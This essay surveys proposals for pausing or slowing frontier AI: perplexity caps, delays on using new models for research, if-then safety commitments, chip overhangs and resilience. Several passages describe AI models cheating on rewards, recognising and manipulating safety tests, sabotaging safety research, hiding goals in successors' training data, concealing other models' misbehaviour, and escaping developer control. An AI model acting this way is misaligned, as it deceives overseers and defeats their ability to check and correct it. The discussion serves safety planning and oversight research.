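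In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the same gap in 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% range from 35% to 75% of the normal speed. Ivanov doubts that the result will necessarily transfer to those models, especially once companies put all their effort into the methods that the limit still allows.

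Halving the speed would still be valuable, and Ivanov says it might even be the right amount of slowing. But it would only delay reaching any level of capability that someone considers too dangerous.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining have scored lower on its tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But they are also better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

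Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he conceded that companies use different test texts, that the measure doesn't capture gains from reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach. Near that minimum, a tiny drop in loss could bring a large rise in intelligence, so a limit would have to be very precise at the point where it mattered most.

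Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and reports from outside auditors who work inside the companies. This combination is harder to manipulate than a single number, but it makes it less clear when a company has crossed the line, because auditors could find one measure alarming and another reassuring.

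Kaplan also supports a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun a small version of this. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to research more capable ones, and it wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation took three months and depended entirely on the last, a 14-day wait would make the cycle about 15% longer and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

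The post objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts. Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal has the same gap, since it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A law with outside inspectors could fix that, but a promise between rivals would still leave each company having to trust the others' figures.

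### The plans compared

| Plan | Last safe place to stop | Main mechanism | Duration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Below the scale of today's leading models | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring from 10²², limits on research | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Inspections, export controls, sanctions, then disruption of projects |
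| *A Narrow Path* | Before AIs improve AIs | National bans, then international institutions | 20 years | National law, later international oversight |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Before AI combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Caps of 10²⁷ operations and 10²⁰ a second, strict liability | No fixed end | Courts, regulators and controls built into chips |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | At the level of the best human minds | Shared control of chips and a rising ceiling | Until about 2040, or later if alignment takes longer | Mutual inspection by the United States and China |
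| *Pacing the Frontier* and the Institute for Progress | Not specified | Tools and agreements that would make a slowdown possible | Not specified | To be developed |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Wherever people would lose the ability to monitor AI | Successive limits, measured partly by perplexity | Each limit lasts until safeguards are adequate | None specified |
| Kaplan's alternative | Before self-improvement escapes human oversight | Several capability and safety measures, and a delay before using new models for research | Not specified | Outside auditors inside companies |

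## Whether restrictions should wait until AGI exists

A government that stops AI development before AGI gives up any help an AGI could have given in making later systems safe. It also acts on a forecast, loses some of the benefits of better AI, and may leave a growing stock of chips for others to use when the halt ends. Someone who thinks superintelligence could be disastrous may therefore prefer to restrict AI later, or to deal with the danger in another way.

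### Waiting for AI that can help

Safety research is slow partly because few people do it. A company with an AGI could put thousands of copies to work on it within days. If so, the best time to slow down is after those copies exist but before anything much more capable does, because a month's delay would then allow far more research than it would today.

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies partly on such help. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect people to struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they plan to use AI to oversee AI. They think automated research could leave "very little calendar time" to react to problems, in which case AI may have to take on more of the safety work too. The plan assumes that capabilities won't jump far ahead if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could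 then test each safety method on current models and prepare for the next few generations.

OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out of its training environment, so that staff can find the weaknesses first. The company also uses AI to help investigate suspicious behaviour by other models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

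Forethought accepts that some work should wait for better AI. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today achieves little in the long run. The same might be true of safety research.

Suppose AGI would do safety research ten times as fast as people, but people still had to do a fifth of the work themselves, mostly checking. By Amdahl's law, the research would go about 3.6 times as fast overall. A five-year pause at AGI would then produce 18 years' worth of safety research, compared with five years' worth from a pause before AGI. Waiting would produce more research on average even if governments had an 80% chance of achieving the early pause and only a 25% chance of achieving the later one. But if the later pause failed, someone might also build superintelligence before the research was done, which could matter much more than the lost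 research.

### Why the help might come too late or be untrustworthy

AGI would speed up both safety research and the development of more capable AI. If both went ten times as fast, ten months of safety work would take one month, but the next model would also arrive in one month instead of ten. Each generation would get no more safety work than before. The plan therefore requires companies to move AI labour from building better models to making them safe, or to stop building better models for a while.

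Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks there may be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), Cotra supports using AI for safety but says that no company had stated what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect to that work. Competition would be strongest during those months. Anthropic has redirected some of its staff, rather than AI labour. In November, it said that dozens of its technical staff had moved to work such as alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

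The first AGIs might also be much better at AI research than at safety research. Developers can quickly test whether a training method works, but it's harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest.

If the AI has goals of its own, it may have reason to do the safety work badly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an AI could hide dangerous goals in the training data it writes for its successor, falsify an experiment, or fail to report another model's bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues want developers to avoid relying on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

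People could check everything, but Cotra says in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours that this slows the work down, and that if people stop checking, they give the AIs enough power to take over. In the example above, increasing the human share of the work from a fifth to a half cuts the speed-up from 3.6 times to 1.8 times.

Some preparations have to start before AGI exists. Governments need years to build vaccine factories and stockpile protective equipment. Forethought adds that the United States and China might agree now to share power and wealth whichever of them builds superintelligence first, since a guaranteed 20% share is better for most purposes than a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has built it, that country has much less reason to share.

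AI help can still be useful despite these objections, but they make it risky to rely on that help without a way to hold back more capable systems while the work goes on. Cotra favours a coordinated slowdown in stages, with safety work at each stage. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 uses a long pause for the same purpose.

### Restrictions that begin when a model passes a test

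Another way to avoid acting too early is to agree now on restrictions that begin only when AI reaches a certain level. AI companies already make **if-then commitments** of this kind, in which they promise to take particular precautions if a model has a particular dangerous ability. A government can support such a commitment without believing that the ability will appear soon.

Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

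OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and while it is still developing one with "Critical" capability. The abilities the framework tracks include AI self-improvement. OpenAI paused Astra in August because it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. The trigger therefore worked before anyone had proved the danger, but only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then announced it was rewriting the framework.

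Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if either of two things happens:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

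"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic also requires the pace to be double the fastest it has sustained, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

METR's assessment shows how hard this threshold is to apply. Its main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9 times, just below double, and its plausible range extends well to either side. METR used a different baseline and a particular index of capability, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the assessment suggests that careful investigators could spend 11 weeks inside a company and still not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

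A threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025 has a similar problem. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated when losing its AI agents would hurt the company more than losing half its researchers and engineers. OpenAI's research staff later said they would give up 40% of their team to keep their coding agents. If they are right, OpenAI was already close to the threshold. Clymer and colleagues thought most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

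### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger for restrictions has to come early enough for people to measure the ability, agree on what the result means and act on it. Even a perfect score on today's tests wouldn't show that a model was dangerous. Cotra thinks the clearest sign would be researchers inside a company making discoveries faster, but calls this a "very late" signal. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

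Faster progress gives less warning. Suppose governments set a trigger three doublings of software efficiency before a dangerous level. The middle column of the table shows how much warning they would have, and the right-hand column shows how much earlier the trigger would have to be to give them six months.

| Time for efficiency to double | Warning from a trigger three doublings early | Doublings needed for six months' warning |
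|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 1 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 |
| 11 days | 33 days | about 17 |

An 11-week assessment would use up most of the three months if doublings came once a month, and would end more than six weeks after the model became dangerous if they came every 11 days. Governments could set a much earlier trigger, but it would take effect at a level that most people consider safe, and the policy would look much like restricting AI now.

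Forethought suggests agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed point, each new model could seem only slightly more worrying than the last. Cotra proposes that companies report their highest internal test scores every three months instead of waiting until they release a model.

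Even a trigger that takes effect in time achieves little if the promised response is weak. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause whatever other companies did, but it no longer does. If it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can stop delaying if it loses its lead. In other cases, it promises measures such as better security, records of all critical AI development and public risk reports. Anthropic argues that if the most careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company has mostly replaced firm commitments with a promise to make arguments that it considers reasonable.

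A law could remove the competitive problem, but it could also allow restrictions only very late. Under Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the US government could ask a judge to block a model only if a near-term disaster were foreseeable, with more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. That test is reasonable for one dangerous model but less suited to a long series of models that each make the next one slightly easier to build.

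Dario Amodei's proposals at the end of November go further. They would require companies to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, and would let the government block training if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Both positions require a way to recognise such a system before it exists.

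### What happens to the chips during a pause

A pause on large training runs doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips or improving algorithms, so when the pause ends, developers may be able to train a far more capable model immediately. People call this unused potential an **overhang**, and some argue that it makes a pause useless or even dangerous.

In an invented example, superintelligence needs about 420 times today's effective compute. Each year, the total computing power of chips normally grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Without a ban, superintelligence would arrive in three years. Governments ban larger training runs for five years, then lift the ban overnight. The table gives the results for different rates of progress during the pause, ignoring the time needed for the final training run.

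| Yearly growth during the pause | Jump when it ends | Time from then to superintelligence | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both stop | none | 3 years | 5 years |
| Chips 1.3 times, algorithms 1.2 times | 9 times | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Chips 2.5 times, algorithms stop | 98 times | 9 months | 2.7 years |
| Chips 2.5 times, algorithms 3 times | 24,000 times | none | 2 years |

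The five-year pause delays superintelligence in every case, because it would otherwise have taken three years. If the pause lasted only two years and chips and algorithms kept improving at their normal rates, there would be no delay. Superintelligence could even arrive sooner if the pause sped up those improvements, for example by prompting a country outside the agreement to start its own crash programme.

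However, researchers may learn less from a year of the pause than from an ordinary year, because they would be studying old models. Without the pause, they would have three years to study increasingly capable models. In the third case, they would have five years with today's models, then a 98-fold jump and nine months. For the pause to leave them better off, a year of it must be worth at least 22% as much as an ordinary year in the second case, 45% in the third and 60% in the last.

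A sudden end to the pause would also undermine Google DeepMind's approach, which relies on gradual increases in computing power to avoid sudden jumps in ability. Governments could prevent this by raising the limit slowly. If they let effective compute grow from its old level at the normal 7.5-fold rate, superintelligence would take another three years and the full five-year delay would remain. But they would have to enforce the agreement for eight years instead of five.

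Forethought mentions the opposite approach of starting the intelligence explosion earlier. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for AI researchers to find all at once later, so the fastest period might be more manageable. But it would also bring AGI closer, so the approach makes sense only if a smoother intelligence explosion is worth more than the lost time to prepare.

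The overhang is therefore a good objection to a short ban that leaves chips and algorithms unrestricted and then ends abruptly. It is a much weaker objection to a plan that restricts both or loosens its limits gradually.

### Preparing for accidents instead of preventing a technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, would concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, for example, better email filters may help more than limits on AI. The same may be true of preparing hospitals to handle an epidemic and power companies to restore electricity after a cyberattack.

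They also think that trying to stop the spread of AI could make some dangers worse, because restrictions leave a few companies or governments in control, and a failure at any one of them then affects everyone. Openly available models spread both power and the ability to defend against attacks. Someone worried about uncontrolled superintelligence wants nearly the opposite, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. Compromise on this point is therefore hard, although both sides can support better public health and computer security.

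Resilience depends on people surviving the first serious mistake and having time to learn from it. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to harms so severe that developers can't wait for them to happen before deciding what to do. Fast progress also leaves less time for recovery. At the tenfold pace that Forethought imagines, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Resilience may well be the better policy for accidents that damage one company or city, but it offers little protection if a single system could permanently take control.

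### The benefits people would give up

Delaying AI would also harm the people who would have benefited from it. Forethought expects rapid progress in AI to bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, and thinks a century of technological progress would probably more than double average incomes. Richer societies also tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, so some of the wealth from AI could help people deal with its dangers. Amodei gives "great benefits" as one reason he doesn't want a complete pause.

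If better AI would eventually prevent one in ten of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a five-year delay would result in about 30 million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by almost two percentage points. By this measure, someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that safety research could halve it should support the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should not.

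However, the delay has to reduce the risk, not just postpone it. If researchers learn nothing useful during the five years, most of the argument for waiting disappears. What people lose by waiting also depends on what governments restrict. A limit on general-purpose systems might exempt specialised medical AI, and people could keep using current models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants a long slowdown, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth.

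### Four quantities behind the disagreement

Much of the argument over timing is about how long the step from AGI to superintelligence takes, how soon people recognise the danger, how much trustworthy work AI can do before it becomes dangerous, and how long an agreement can last.

The first two determine whether governments can wait at all. Suppose they need a year after AGI to agree that the danger is real and another 30 months to negotiate a halt. Waiting then works only if the step to superintelligence takes more than three and a half years. If they instead recognise the danger within three months and, having prepared in advance, can stop development within another six, they need nine months in total. Waiting then works if the step takes a year, but not if it takes six months.

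The other two determine what a halt achieves. If AI makes safety research 3.6 times faster, a five-year pause at AGI produces slightly less of it than a 20-year halt below AGI. If an agreement below AGI could last only ten years, the later pause would produce almost twice as much, provided the AI's work was trustworthy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement they propose, so its supporters can't assume it would last for decades.

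Researchers can gather evidence on some of these quantities before AGI exists. They can give current models safety problems with known answers and measure how much checking the results need. They can also instruct a model to sabotage the work and see how often people notice. If a small team could reliably catch the sabotage, the case for waiting would be stronger, although a more capable model might hide it better.
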